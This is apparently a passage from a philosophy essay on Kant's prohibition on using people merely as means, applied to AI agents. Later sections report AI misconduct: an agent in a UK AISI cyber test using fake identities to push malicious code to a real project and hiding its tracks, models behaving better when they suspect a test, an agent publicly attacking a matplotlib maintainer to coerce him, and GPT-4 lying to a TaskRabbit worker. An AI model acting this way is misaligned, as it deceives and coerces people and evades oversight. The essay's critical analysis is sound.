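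These ends may include pleasure or closeness, but also avoiding pregnancy or protecting oneself emotionally. A woman may consent to sex without knowing that her partner wants her as a prop in a pornographic fantasy, but she can't share an end she doesn't know about. Two people who both want one of them to be treated like an object may share that end, and the paper doesn't object to this.

*Beyond Consent* requires each partner actually to adopt the other's ends. This is much stronger than the test drawn from the false promise, which requires only that the lender *could* adopt the borrower's end. It is closer to Kant's positive command to treat people as ends, which he explains by saying that another person's ends must, as far as possible, also be mine. So a couple who fall short of this requirement have not necessarily used each other merely as means.

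Asking people to change what they want to suit a partner is also dangerous, especially if one of them is already used to giving way. *Beyond Consent* acknowledges that oppression affects which ends people set, and that for many women a central sexual end is to avoid being raped. It therefore holds that people need to be able to set sexual ends of their own before they can share them. This requirement is sensible, but a person who has trouble forming wishes of her own may find it easier to say no than to negotiate a common purpose.

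Sharing an end also does not give anyone permission to act on it. A couple may both want a child even if one of them does not want sex tonight. *Beyond Consent* can reply that sharing ends is a continuing process, so a partner who ignores "not tonight" has stopped sharing the other's ends. But then the refusal decides the matter, whatever larger purpose the couple share, as defenders of consent have always held.

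## Using people who were never asked, from passers-by to the third parties of AI agents

A partner's "not tonight" is decisive because nobody may have sex with her unless she agrees. Yet we use many other people without their agreement, and they seem to have nothing to complain about. In an example from Japa Pallikkathayil, you look out of the window before leaving home to see whether pedestrians are wearing coats, using them to decide whether to wear yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which someone moves so that another person blocks the light from her eyes.

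Nobody in these examples has agreed to anything, so both uses fail a strict actual consent test. The glance from the window also fails the possible consent test, because the pedestrians can't stop you from looking by objecting. The person who provides the shade can step aside if he notices you, but not if he is asleep on a beach, and it would be absurd to forbid anyone to sit in a sleeping man's shadow.

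A defender of these tests could deny that you use the pedestrians. This reply fits Kerstein's definition of use fairly well, since looking at people from a window hardly counts as doing something to or with them. It fits Kleingeld's definition less well, because the pedestrians serve your end in your reasoning about the weather.

Another defence, that people who go out in public agree to be seen, fails because a glance at their clothes can be permissible even if they refuse. Suppose a pedestrian wears a badge asking strangers not to draw conclusions from her clothes. You could still look at her coat and fetch your own without wronging her.

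Neither example is a problem for the tests of rational consent and shared ends. The pedestrians have no good reason to object, and your being warm doesn't conflict with their plans. In a note to *Never Merely as a Means*, Melissa Fahmy accepts that rational consent accounts avoid the problem, but she thinks Kerstein's hybrid account condemns the glance. She seems to be mistaken about the version in his 2009 article, which condemns a use only if the person can neither consent to it nor share the agent's end.

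### Arresting someone who objects

The stakes are higher when a police officer arrests a suspect who objects. His objection doesn't stop her, so by the possible consent test she seems to use him merely as a means. Pallikkathayil points out that this verdict conflicts with common sense and with Kant's own political philosophy. By her count, Kant permits force in at least four situations: to defend oneself and one's possessions where no state can be set up, to make others leave a lawless condition and join a state, to enforce the law, and to punish criminals.

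O'Neill writes that people who are able to dissent can require whoever is acting to change course, to stop or "to override the dissent". If someone whose dissent is overridden still counts as able to dissent, then the suspect was able to dissent and the arrest passes O'Neill's test. Fahmy replies that O'Neill never explains how overriding a refusal differs from ignoring it, and that the phrase contradicts O'Neill's requirement that a refusal be able to prevent or change the act. The phrase would also excuse a mugger, unless overriding someone requires an authority that muggers lack, and a defender who says this relies on an account of who has authority over whom.

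Kleingeld denies that an officer who lawfully arrests escaped convicts uses them, since the arrest is her objective. But many lawful arrests have a further purpose. If a city arrests pickpockets before a festival to frighten off others, it uses those it arrests as a means. For state coercion in general, Kleingeld turns to Kant's later political writings, where coercion rests on the imagined consent of the parties to an original contract and on the actual consent of "active" citizens to their laws. In that sense, the suspect may have agreed to the arrest in advance.

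This answer still relies on consent, but only in a very weak sense. Kant did not count women or domestic servants as active citizens, so on his own terms the police could arrest them under laws to which they had never agreed. A tourist caught stealing has not agreed to the local laws either. Even a citizen who voted for the law against theft has hardly agreed to this arrest in the way Kleingeld requires an employee to agree to a job. It seems more natural to say that the officer doesn't need the suspect's consent.

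### Accounts that begin with duties

Pallikkathayil and Fahmy both conclude that we have to know what people owe one another before we can tell who is using whom merely as a means. Pallikkathayil takes the pedestrians to show that relationships "can fail to be cooperative without being manipulative". We need to know people's rights to tell which uncooperative uses are wrong, and these rights depend partly on political decisions.

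A walker crosses a farmer's field to reach the beach without asking him. She needs his permission unless the law gives the public access to open land. A legislature could reasonably decide either way, since nothing about walking or fields settles the question beforehand. This is plausible for fields but much less so for bodies, since no parliament could make it acceptable to take a healthy man's kidney by force, which is why the word "partly" matters a good deal in Pallikkathayil's view.

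Fahmy turns the idea into a definition. An agent uses another person merely as a means exactly when:

1. she uses that person to reach her end, and
2. by doing so, she breaks a duty to that person, whether consent-sensitive or consent-insensitive.

Fahmy takes this distinction between duties from the legal theorist Victor Tadros. Most duties about property and bodies are consent-sensitive. You can release me from the duty not to take your car by lending it to me, and a boxer releases his opponent from the duty not to hit him.

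A consent-insensitive duty may forbid something the other person has agreed to. Fahmy believes that duties against killing and disrespect work this way. Such a duty may also require us to act without anyone's agreement. We should look after an unconscious stranger even though he can't consent, and judges, jailers and police officers, whose authority comes from a legitimate office, should do their jobs even if the people they deal with object.

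On this account, an officer who arrests a suspect without excessive force may well use him, but she doesn't use him merely as a means. Glancing at the pedestrians doesn't treat them merely as means either, unless people in public places have some claim to privacy that you have ignored. Fahmy thinks her account has the advantage of making us ask whether they have such a claim.

Her treatment of the arrest needs one more step. The officer's duty to enforce the law is presumably owed to the public, but the definition concerns duties to the person who is used. We normally owe everyone a consent-sensitive duty not to seize them, and the suspect has not released the officer from it. So the arrest passes only if the officer's role cancels that duty or means that the officer never had it. Calling the duty to enforce the law consent-insensitive doesn't explain how this happens, though Kant's political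 philosophy may well do so.

Fahmy also thinks the consent tests go wrong because Kant's readers have mistaken one example, the false promise, for a universal rule. The false promise involves a consent-sensitive duty, since nobody may take another person's money without that person's valid consent. She doubts that either O'Neill's account or Kleingeld's would condemn any innocent act if we applied them only where such duties are at issue. This concession lets us keep using the consent tests for loans, surgery and sex. Kant's text gives her some support. Just after the false promise, he says that people who violate the rights of others intend to use them merely as means, which suggests that he had rights in mind from the start.

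### Whether the prohibition still does any work

If we have to know that a use violates a duty before we can say that it treats someone merely as a means, we can never use the mere-means prohibition to find out that something is wrong, because we would already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related worry that accounts of this kind can be no clearer than the moral ideas they rely on, such as dignity and rights.

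Fahmy answers by comparing the prohibition with wrongful coercion. To tell whether a threat coerces someone wrongfully, we need to know what the person making it is entitled to do, as well as whether the person threatened felt she had no choice. Nobody thinks this makes the idea of coercion useless. A landlord who threatens to sue a tenant for unpaid rent may frighten her just as much as one who threatens to break her windows, but only the second coerces her wrongfully, because landlords are entitled to sue for unpaid rent.

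She adds that we can still derive duties from the Formula of Humanity's positive command to treat people as ends. Like Thomas Hill, she thinks that using someone merely as a means is using them without also treating them as an end, so the prohibition on doing so depends on the positive command. The prohibition covers one way of failing to treat people as ends, which she calls wrongful instrumentalization. A man who deceives a lender and a man who ignores a drowning stranger both fail to respect someone, but only the man who deceives the lender exploits a person for his own purposes.

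I would not want to give up that distinction, and neither would most people who have felt used. But it helps us sort wrongs, not discover them. It is also not clear that Fahmy's account meets the standard set by the comparison with coercion, because coercion usually has further consequences, such as cancelling a person's contract or excusing what she did. Perhaps using someone merely as a means has similar consequences. The false promiser has gained something from the lender and ought to give it back, while the man who ignored the stranger has nothing to return. If that is generally true, the label helps determine what a wrongdoer ought to do afterwards, though Fahmy does not claim this much for it.

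### Taking what belongs to someone

Kleingeld's account seems to rely on rights too, since she holds that a thief uses his victim even if he never thinks about her. In Fahmy's example, a thief takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car. Kleingeld points out that Fahmy also counts this as using the owner. For Fahmy, the thief does something to "some aspect of" his victim, namely her property or her right to it.

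The two philosophers therefore agree that the thief uses the owner, but taking the bag counts as using her only because she has a right to it. If she had thrown it away an hour earlier, the man could have picked it up without using anyone. So on Kleingeld's account too, we sometimes have to know who owns what before we can tell whether one person has used another.

Kleingeld could therefore answer the earlier examples by saying that a man's shadow does not belong to him as his bag does, so someone who uses the shadow does not use the man. Similarly, the fact that it is cold outside does not belong to the pedestrians. This reply would make her account more plausible but also bring it closer to Fahmy's. They would still disagree about the arrest, and about whether using someone always requires their consent.

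### People whom nobody uses

All of these accounts leave out people who suffer from someone's actions but are of no use to him. In *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, Martin Sticker proposes that the formula's prohibition on treating people merely as means should cover only the people we use, while its command to treat people as ends should cover everyone we treat in any way. Elsewhere, Sticker suggests a separate category, treating someone as a mere thing, for wrongs of neglect, indifference and complacency.

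Oliver Sensen, one of Kleingeld's critics, gives an example in which chemical runoff from your mine poisons your neighbour's well. He thinks a ban on using people merely as means is too narrow if it doesn't cover this case. Kleingeld replies that you did use your neighbour merely as a means if you deliberately treated her land as a convenient dump, without asking her and for your own benefit. If you were careless, you didn't use her, but you still violated the Formula of Humanity by failing to treat her as an end.

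Her well is poisoned whichever half of the formula you have violated, but the distinction is useful for thinking about AI agents because they can easily do harm through carelessness. Suppose an agent looking for cheap flights sends so many requests to a travel website that the site stops working, and a woman trying to get home to a sick parent can no longer book a ticket. The agent has not used her, so on any reading that limits the mere-means prohibition to use, her complaint has to rest on the positive command.

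### Reading what strangers have posted

Other third parties do serve an AI agent's purposes. Whether software can have a maxim or owe anyone a duty is a separate question, so it helps to imagine a human assistant doing the same things for the same employer.

Suppose a hiker asks an agent whether a mountain path is open. The agent reads posts by strangers who walked the path last week and reports that a bridge is down. This is much like looking at the pedestrians' coats. The walkers have no good reason to object, and the agent's purpose doesn't conflict with theirs, so the tests of rational consent and shared ends allow it. Fahmy's account also allows it, unless the agent has ignored a claim the walkers have.

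A defender of actual consent has a better reply here than in the case of the coats, because people usually post things for others to read. But Kleingeld requires a person to know how and why someone will use her, and the walkers may never have imagined that software would read their posts on behalf of a stranger. If we relax this requirement and treat every public post as consent to any reading of it, we allow too much. A woman would then count as consenting even if her violent former husband asked an agent to go through ten years of her public posts to work out where she lives and when she is out.

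The rational consent and shared ends accounts condemn this search, since she has overwhelming reasons to refuse and the husband's purpose threatens everything she wants. Fahmy's account also condemns it if people have a right not to be tracked in this way, which seems very likely. The right is harder to establish in less dramatic cases. For example, countries could reasonably adopt different rules about whether an employer may have an agent summarise everything a job applicant has written online. Where a country has no rule yet, an account that starts with people's rights gives little help to someone designing such an agent. A strict consent test gives a definite answer, but it also forbids checking whether the bridge is down.

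The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if using information derived from people counts as using them, the ban on using people merely as means applies to the practices of technology companies and of biobanks, which store human tissue for research. The choice between these accounts would then matter for many people who have never met the agent or its principal.

### Writing to an expert

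Suppose the agent is trying to identify a plant its principal has photographed, and writes to a botanist it has never dealt with. She didn't ask for the message, and reading it takes a minute of her time. If taking that minute without her consent were enough to use her merely as a means, then asking any stranger for consent would also use them merely as a means, since it takes up their attention too. Any workable consent test therefore has to exempt the request itself.

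With that exception, all the readings allow an honest message. The botanist can delete it, and if she answers, she knows what she is helping with. The verdict changes if the agent signs as a struggling student while working for a garden centre. She may agree to help a student without agreeing to do unpaid work for a business. It is less clear whether the agent must volunteer that it is software. Kleingeld's requirement that people understand how someone will use them suggests that it should, at least if the botanist would care. Fahmy would ask whether the botanist has a right to know.

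A different problem arises when many agents contact the same person. If a thousand agents each send the botanist one polite question, she may spend her morning deleting them. Yet each agent leaves her free to refuse, and she has hardly any reason to object to one more message, so no message fails a test that considers each use separately. Pallikkathayil's point about political decisions helps here, because a country could set up a register of people who don't want such requests and require agents to consult it. If the botanist were on it, an agent that wrote to her anyway would violate a consent-sensitive duty that did not exist before the register.

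### Taking personal data

Suppose an AI agent working on another task breaks into a health insurer's online portal, which holds patients' records. The break-in seems unacceptable even though it does very little damage.

This is easy to explain if we begin with duties. Someone who enters a system without permission wrongs whoever has the right to control it, even if they do little damage. But the intruder doesn't necessarily use the patients. If an agent breaks into a portal only to reach something else, the patients are like the spectator whom the usher pushes aside. The agent uses them, if at all, only when information about them serves its purpose.

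Imagine, then, that an agent copies thousands of health records without permission for a study of a rare disease. It harms nobody and deletes the records afterwards. This case and the mountain path make a useful pair, because most people would condemn the copying and allow the agent to read the walkers' posts:

- Strict tests of actual and possible consent condemn both, since neither the patients nor the walkers agreed or had a chance to refuse.
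- Parfit's version of rational consent and the shared ends test may allow both. Most of the patients have sufficient reason to want the study to succeed, and it conflicts with none of their plans.
- Fahmy's account allows the agent to read the posts but condemns the copying, because patients are owed confidentiality unless they agree to give it up.

A defender of rational consent could use Parfit's reply about sex and say that the patients could rationally agree to the study, but not to anyone taking their records without asking. That may be right, but the defender then has to explain why the walkers could rationally agree to let strangers read their posts without asking. The obvious explanation is that patients have a right to control their records, but the walkers have no such right over posts they have published.

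Kleingeld could separate the two cases by extending her answer about theft, since a medical record is at least as closely connected with a person as a shopping bag is. The comparison isn't perfect, because a patient whose record someone copies keeps the record but loses control over who knows about her illness. To explain why that loss matters, Kleingeld would again have to say what the patient has a right to control.

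### Deceiving a stranger

The readings agree again about deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found an example in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. To see what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions were unlike those in which the public uses such models.

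In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept, and the agent pressed one of them to approve the code through fake identities it had created. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

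Nobody had told the agent either to deceive anyone or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened.

What the agent did to the maintainer was wrong on all the readings. He had not agreed to take part in an attack, and he had every reason to refuse. He wanted to keep the software safe, while the agent's proximate end was to get malicious code into it. The agent also violated a duty not to deceive him. Its conduct fails the possible consent test because, although he refused the code and it did not go in, he had no chance to refuse the deception. The same is true of the customer who turns down a fraudulent repair because it costs too much. The agent also treated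 public opposition as an obstacle to get around, which Kleingeld's condition of principle forbids.

The problem was the fake identities, which took away the maintainer's chance to judge the submission for what it was. Submitting code that nobody has asked for is not wrong in itself, since open-source projects depend on it. An honest submission is like the message to the botanist, because it is an offer that the maintainer can accept or turn down.

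However, the agent may not have taken the maintainer for a real person. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it likely that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. In a similar example from Kleingeld, a woman at a festival sits on a man because she mistakes him for a bag, and so does not use a person.

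AISI's researchers later replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

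These results make the comparison with the festival much less convincing. The woman would presumably get up if someone told her she was sitting on a man, but the model went on attacking at the same rate. Its stated belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore does little to explain or excuse the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may not behave well towards the next maintainer.

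An agent can also use a maintainer merely as a means without hiding anything from him. Anthropic describes an incident that happened outside such tests. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. Before he refused, the agent had only made him an offer, which every reading permits. His refusal did change what the agent did next, but only by prompting it to coerce him, as refusing a mugger might.

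## When agreement is not enough, from exploitation to people hired by AI agents

The matplotlib maintainer refused the agent's code, so he clearly objected. It is harder to decide whether an agent can use someone merely as a means after they have agreed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Nancy Davis (1984). A mother can't afford to give her children a good education. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave, and she accepts. She may understand exactly what he wants from her and why. He also hasn't coerced her, if coercion means threatening to make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, because her life would go on as before if she refused.

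He seems to pass most of the tests. She has consented, and she could have stopped him by refusing. Parfit thinks people have strong reasons to care about their own children, so she may also have sufficient reason to agree. If she would give up her other plans for the sake of the schooling, she can share his end of having her service. He clearly fails only the Kantian versions of rational consent, because accepting slavery conflicts with respect for humanity.

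Much depends on whether she can leave. If she can't, her refusal no longer stops him on the second morning, and what he does from then on fails O'Neill's test. He might answer that she gave irrevocable consent in advance, like Parfit's patients before the days of anaesthetics. But those patients gave up their say only for the length of an operation, while she gives up hers for good. If she can instead quit whenever she likes, although he will then stop paying the fees, the arrangement looks more like a very bad job than like slavery, and it passes the tests of actual and possible consent. Many people would still say he is just using her.

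There are at least three ways to explain what he does wrong. Perhaps her consent was not genuine. Perhaps it was genuine but could not release him from what he owed her. Or perhaps he exploited her, and exploitation is wrong for reasons that have little to do with consent.

### Consent under duress

Blöser objects that an actual consent account can't properly criticise people who sell overpriced water to the thirsty or run sweatshops, since their customers and workers agree to the terms. Kleingeld replies that such agreement is not genuine. Price gougers and sweatshop owners know that the people they deal with have no other way to get basic necessities, and they set their prices and wages accordingly. She regards such consent as coerced, though she grants there is room for debate.

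But a lack of alternatives doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A woman with appendicitis in a town with one surgeon has no alternative to the operation, but her consent to it is valid. A thirsty man who pays a gouger $50 for a bottle of water would have had just as little choice if the price had been $1, and nobody would say that a seller who charged him $1 used him merely as a means. The difference must lie in the price. But then we have to judge the price unfair before we can say that he didn't genuinely consent, so the lack of consent no longer explains what is wrong with the sale. Kleingeld's wording invites this objection, because she says that price gougers charge exploitive prices "by definition".

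She could avoid the circularity by looking at how the seller reasons. The gouger charges $50 because the man can't go anywhere else, and would charge less if there were another shop across the road. Her plan depends on his helplessness, and we can see this without deciding what a fair price would be. This reply suits Kleingeld's agent-focused account, but it also applies to a street vendor who adds two dollars to the price of an umbrella when it rains. To excuse the vendor, we would have to say that he doesn't add *too much*, which brings back the question of a fair price. The reply may also fail to cover a sweatshop owner who pays what every other factory in town pays and has never wondered why anyone accepts it.

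It is also uncomfortable to tell a seamstress that her agreement doesn't count. If her employer may use only people who genuinely consent, he could comply by firing her, which would leave her with no income when she presumably wants better pay. Kleingeld can say that a decent wage would make her consent genuine, but she would have no more alternatives than before, so the wage would again determine whether her consent is genuine.

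This explanation is weakest in the mother's case. Her children already have a school, even if it isn't a good one, so she does not lack a basic necessity as the thirsty man does.

### Duties that consent cannot waive

Fahmy can accept that the mother's consent is genuine and still condemn the rich man. Under an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, nobody wrongs a person who has consented. Fahmy thinks few people believe this without qualification, and she uses the examples of consent to killing and to disrespect to show that Kant did not either.

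She borrows a proposal from Tadros to work out which duties consent can't waive. If it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for a certain goal, your consent doesn't make it right for me to do it to you for that goal. Kant held that people can't release themselves from their duties to themselves, because a duty you could drop whenever you liked would not bind you. On Tadros's proposal, these duties also limit what you can permit others to do.

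We then need to know what people owe to themselves. To decide this, Fahmy asks whether an act would harm the capacity for morality that gives a person dignity, or would deny that she is the equal of everyone else. Killing destroys that capacity. So if I may not kill myself for some optional purpose of mine, you may not kill me for it even if I agree, and if you do, you use me merely as a means. Fahmy doesn't think this rules out every assisted death. Kant left open whether a man with rabies acted wrongly when he killed himself to avoid harming others in his madness, and Fahmy thinks a patient about to lose her reason may be in a different position from someone who only wants to escape suffering.

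Consent to disrespect is a less extreme case. Suppose a woman ridicules a colleague at every meeting to distract everyone from her own mistakes, and he has told her that he doesn't mind. Kant held that people may not forfeit the respect they can demand from others. On Fahmy's account, the man's permission therefore has no effect, and the woman uses him merely as a means.

Slave contracts fail for the same reason. Fahmy distinguishes agreements that people should not make from agreements that have no moral effect. If you lend a con man your car for a swindle, you do something wrong, but he hasn't stolen the car. If you sign yourself over as a slave, your signature gives nobody a right to you, and anyone who treats you as property still wrongs you. So the rich man uses the mother merely as a means, however carefully she considered his offer. Fahmy suspects that Kleingeld condemns the genocidal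 dictator for the wrong reason, since it may not matter whether the dictator cares about consent if nobody can validly consent to such experiments.

Fahmy's account also risks circularity. She writes that people who violate these duties to themselves use themselves merely as means. If she identified the duties that way, she would be explaining the prohibition by appealing to it. She avoids this by deriving the duties from the positive command to treat humanity as an end, but her verdicts are then only as definite as our idea of dignity. For example, if the mother may quit at any time, it is unclear whether she denies her equality with the rich man by bringing him his slippers, since butlers do the same for a living.

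The account also gives little basis for objecting to how the man who needs water is treated. Paying $50 for a bottle doesn't harm his capacity for morality and isn't servile. The philosopher Peter Schaber holds that people can't waive the duty others have not to exploit them. Fahmy points out that Schaber gives no general way to identify duties that can't be waived, which leaves him open to the charge of being arbitrary.

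### Exploitation without mere use

One could leave the consent tests as they are and condemn the gouger for taking unfair advantage of her customer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a hallmark of exploitation. On this view, his consent is valid, so she didn't steal his $50, but she still wronged him by charging so much. If a bottle normally costs $2, she ought to give him back $48. That seems about right, since one would expect her to return the whole $50 if he had never consented.

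This explanation is not circular if we can say what a fair price is without mentioning exploitation. The price of the same bottle a week earlier is a reasonable starting point, but past wages don't help us find a fair wage in a town where wages have always been low.

It narrows Kant's prohibition. If the rich man exploits the mother but does not use her merely as a means, people who say he is "just using her" are mistaken. It would be strange if Fahmy's category of wrongful instrumentalization left out a man who keeps a slave.

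The cases may need different explanations. Slavery is wrong at any price, so plausibly no consent could permit it. Selling water becomes unobjectionable once the price is low enough, which suggests that the original bargain was wrong because it was unfair, not because nobody agreed to it. A sweatshop may be wrong in both ways if it pays very little and its supervisors also humiliate the staff.

### AI agents as employers

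In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It describes a test in which the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The model asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

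The worker did the job GPT-4 had asked for, but thought it would help someone with poor eyesight, when it actually helped software get past a barrier against software. The worker had asked about this, so the answer evidently mattered. The lie therefore fails the tests of actual and possible consent. The verdict is less certain under rational consent and shared ends, because the job took little effort and may not have conflicted with anything the worker wanted.

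Companies have since built services for this kind of hiring. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. An AI agent can search the profiles, post a task and pay whoever does it.

It is unclear how many of the tasks come from AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. They traced 99 of these to channels meant for software, although a person may have been behind some of them. The site's data still listed the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99. The median price was $25 per worker. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as human and 72 as agent or bot, but the labels came from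 users or the platforms and could not be checked from the public data.

RentAHuman's founder said that people who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). In October, someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." An artist who wanted to try the platform had offered $70 for the job.

### What a worker has to know

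Workers have to know what the task is, including how they must prove they have done it. YeckehZaare found that 31% of the listings asked for proof of identity and 19% asked for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. A worker could not tell any of this from the advertised price. A worker who reads the whole listing can agree to these demands, but if an agent mentions them only after the work is done, the worker's agreement did not cover them.

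It is harder to say how much workers have to know about the purpose. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. According to Pérez Colomé, the listing gave no reason. Kleingeld requires consent to serving the agent's end, so on a strict reading the requester used this person merely as a means. That verdict seems harsh, since the worker knew that no purpose had been given and took the job anyway.

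*A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in JURIST, describes a more worrying, hypothetical case of leaving out the purpose. Someone tells an agent to find out all it can about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when the target leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address the target visits in the afternoon, and another to report which car is outside a house at night. Each worker understands the errand and its immediate result, but only the agent and its principal know that the errands are being used to track someone. Mehta and Deshkumar found a real listing that asked workers to locate a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person.

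So it isn't enough for the test to require that workers know the proximate end, because each worker could know it and still be helping a stalker. A better rule would be that requesters may not hide a purpose to keep workers from refusing. Under this rule, the stalker acts wrongly, but the Porto job is permissible if the requester simply didn't bother to explain. Nor does a photographer have to be told about every later use of a picture.

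Whether workers must know that an AI is hiring them probably depends on the job. If the job is to photograph a shop front once, most people would care more about who will pay. An AI agent is not a legal person, and JURIST points out that the contract must therefore be with someone else, such as the developer, the owner of the account or the platform. A worker who doesn't know which one it is has nobody to pursue for the money. One of Mehta and Deshkumar's researchers applied for a task on RentAHuman, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid.

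A permanent job is different because a company can be the formal employer even when an AI agent does the hiring. The company Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of it. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay and legal protection. But RetailWire reports that Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs itself flagged this as behaviour that needed guardrails.

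Kleingeld's account requires people to consent to the *manner* in which someone will use them, and working under an AI manager for months is a large part of that manner. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna later gave one worker warnings and extra training before recommending dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Someone might reasonably accept such a manager, especially as a co-founder said that a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. An applicant would still want to know about the AI manager before taking the job.

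Luna's silence was not as bad as GPT-4's lie, because an applicant who cared could ask and get a true answer. But few people applying for a job in a shop would think to ask whether the manager was human.

### Fifty stories about sleep

In an invented example, an AI agent pays fifty people $5 each to write a story about a time they couldn't sleep. It then publishes the stories, with the writers' names, as testimonials for a pillow none of them has used.

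The writers agreed to tell a story but not to recommend a pillow, so the agent fails any test of actual consent. It also fails O'Neill's test, because they had no chance to stop a use they didn't know about. Korsgaard's version gives a less clear verdict, because the plan doesn't strictly depend on the writers' ignorance. Some of them might knowingly have sold a fake testimonial, and the advertisements would have worked just as well. To condemn the plan, she would have to describe the act as *tricking* people out of a testimonial, much as a defender has to describe the surgeon as taking organs by force.

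For Parfit, it matters what each writer has to lose. A nurse whose patients ask her about sleep has a strong reason not to appear to endorse something she has never seen. A writer with a very common name may lose almost nothing, and so could perhaps rationally agree. Papadaki and Blöser can say that helping to deceive customers conflicts with respect for humanity, whatever each writer has to lose.

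On the shared ends test, the agent uses some of the fifty writers merely as means and not others, which is odd because it sent them all the same message. Its proximate end is to get stories that it can pass off as praise from customers. Only writers who don't mind misleading people can share that end. Kerstein's hybrid account divides the fifty in the same way, since none of them had a chance to refuse.

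On Fahmy's account, the verdict depends on what the agent bought for its $5. A person who sells a story may well sell the right to print it, but she is very unlikely to be selling the right to put her name to an invented recommendation. If the writers didn't sell that right, the agent violated a consent-sensitive duty to all fifty of them.

Telling the writers that they are dealing with an AI would not help, because they still wouldn't know about the pillow. Telling them that the stories may be "for marketing" would help only a little, because a writer could reasonably expect an advertisement to present hers as a story about a bad night, not as the words of a satisfied customer.

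Suppose the agent explains everything, and forty people drop out. The ten who stay have agreed and could have refused, so the main victims are now the customers who believe the testimonials. It is less clear whether the agent also uses the ten merely as means. Kleingeld would say it was wrong to ask them. Kant thought that liars violate a duty to themselves, so on Tadros's proposal, the ten may be unable to release the agent by agreeing to lie for it. But Fahmy thinks that people who lend a car for a swindle give effective consent to the use of the car, and it isn't obvious that lending a name is different.

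Raising the pay to $500 makes less difference than one might expect, because the agent still tricks the writers if it hides the pillow. Parfit's test is the most sensitive to the change, since the raise gives the writer with the common name more reason to accept. If the agent discloses the pillow, the extra money makes the offer harder to turn down, but it doesn't make the testimonials true.

Pay matters more when the agent is honest about the job. Suppose the agent wants the stories for an anthology and says so, and a good story takes two hours to write. The writers know what they are agreeing to, but they earn $2.50 an hour. If the agent picked people who can't find other work because such people will accept so little, they have the same complaint as sweatshop workers.

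### A principal's permission and a user's consent

If the pillow company told its agent to get fifty testimonials by Friday and didn't care how, the company would be responsible for much of what followed, but its instruction wouldn't count as the writers' consent. The company can let the agent spend company money, but it can't authorise the agent to put words in strangers' mouths, because it has no right to do that itself.

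This is easy to miss when several parties pass a task along. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes users who give tasks to AI agents, which delegate them to human workers, so that responsibility spreads along the chain. Each party may have permission from the one before, while the person whose house the worker photographs has not given any. An agent that goes beyond its instructions may not even have its user's permission. JURIST notes that an agent with a broad goal can produce an unlawful instruction that its user never wrote or reviewed and could not have predicted.

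Consent can also fall short when an agent says yes on its principal's behalf. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots (December 2026) can send emails and buy things for their users. A user who had to approve every message would have little use for one. People can consent to many acts at once, as the bus driver does by agreeing to carry passengers in general, but the driver has a fair idea of what passengers will do. A woman who asks an agent to keep her kitchen stocked has agreed to let it buy coffee, including brands she has never heard of. The agent's access to her accounts is much wider than that, but she hasn't agreed to a $900 coffee machine, even if her card would cover it.

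The gap is more serious when the agent accepts someone else's terms. Suppose it signs her up for a fitness app and ticks a box that lets the company sell her health data. On Schaber's view, people consent only if they believe they are giving permission, and she didn't know the box existed. The company might reply that she knew her agent would accept terms for her, and that people tick such boxes unread all the time. That is true, but it is a stronger reason not to rely on such boxes than to count this one as her consent.

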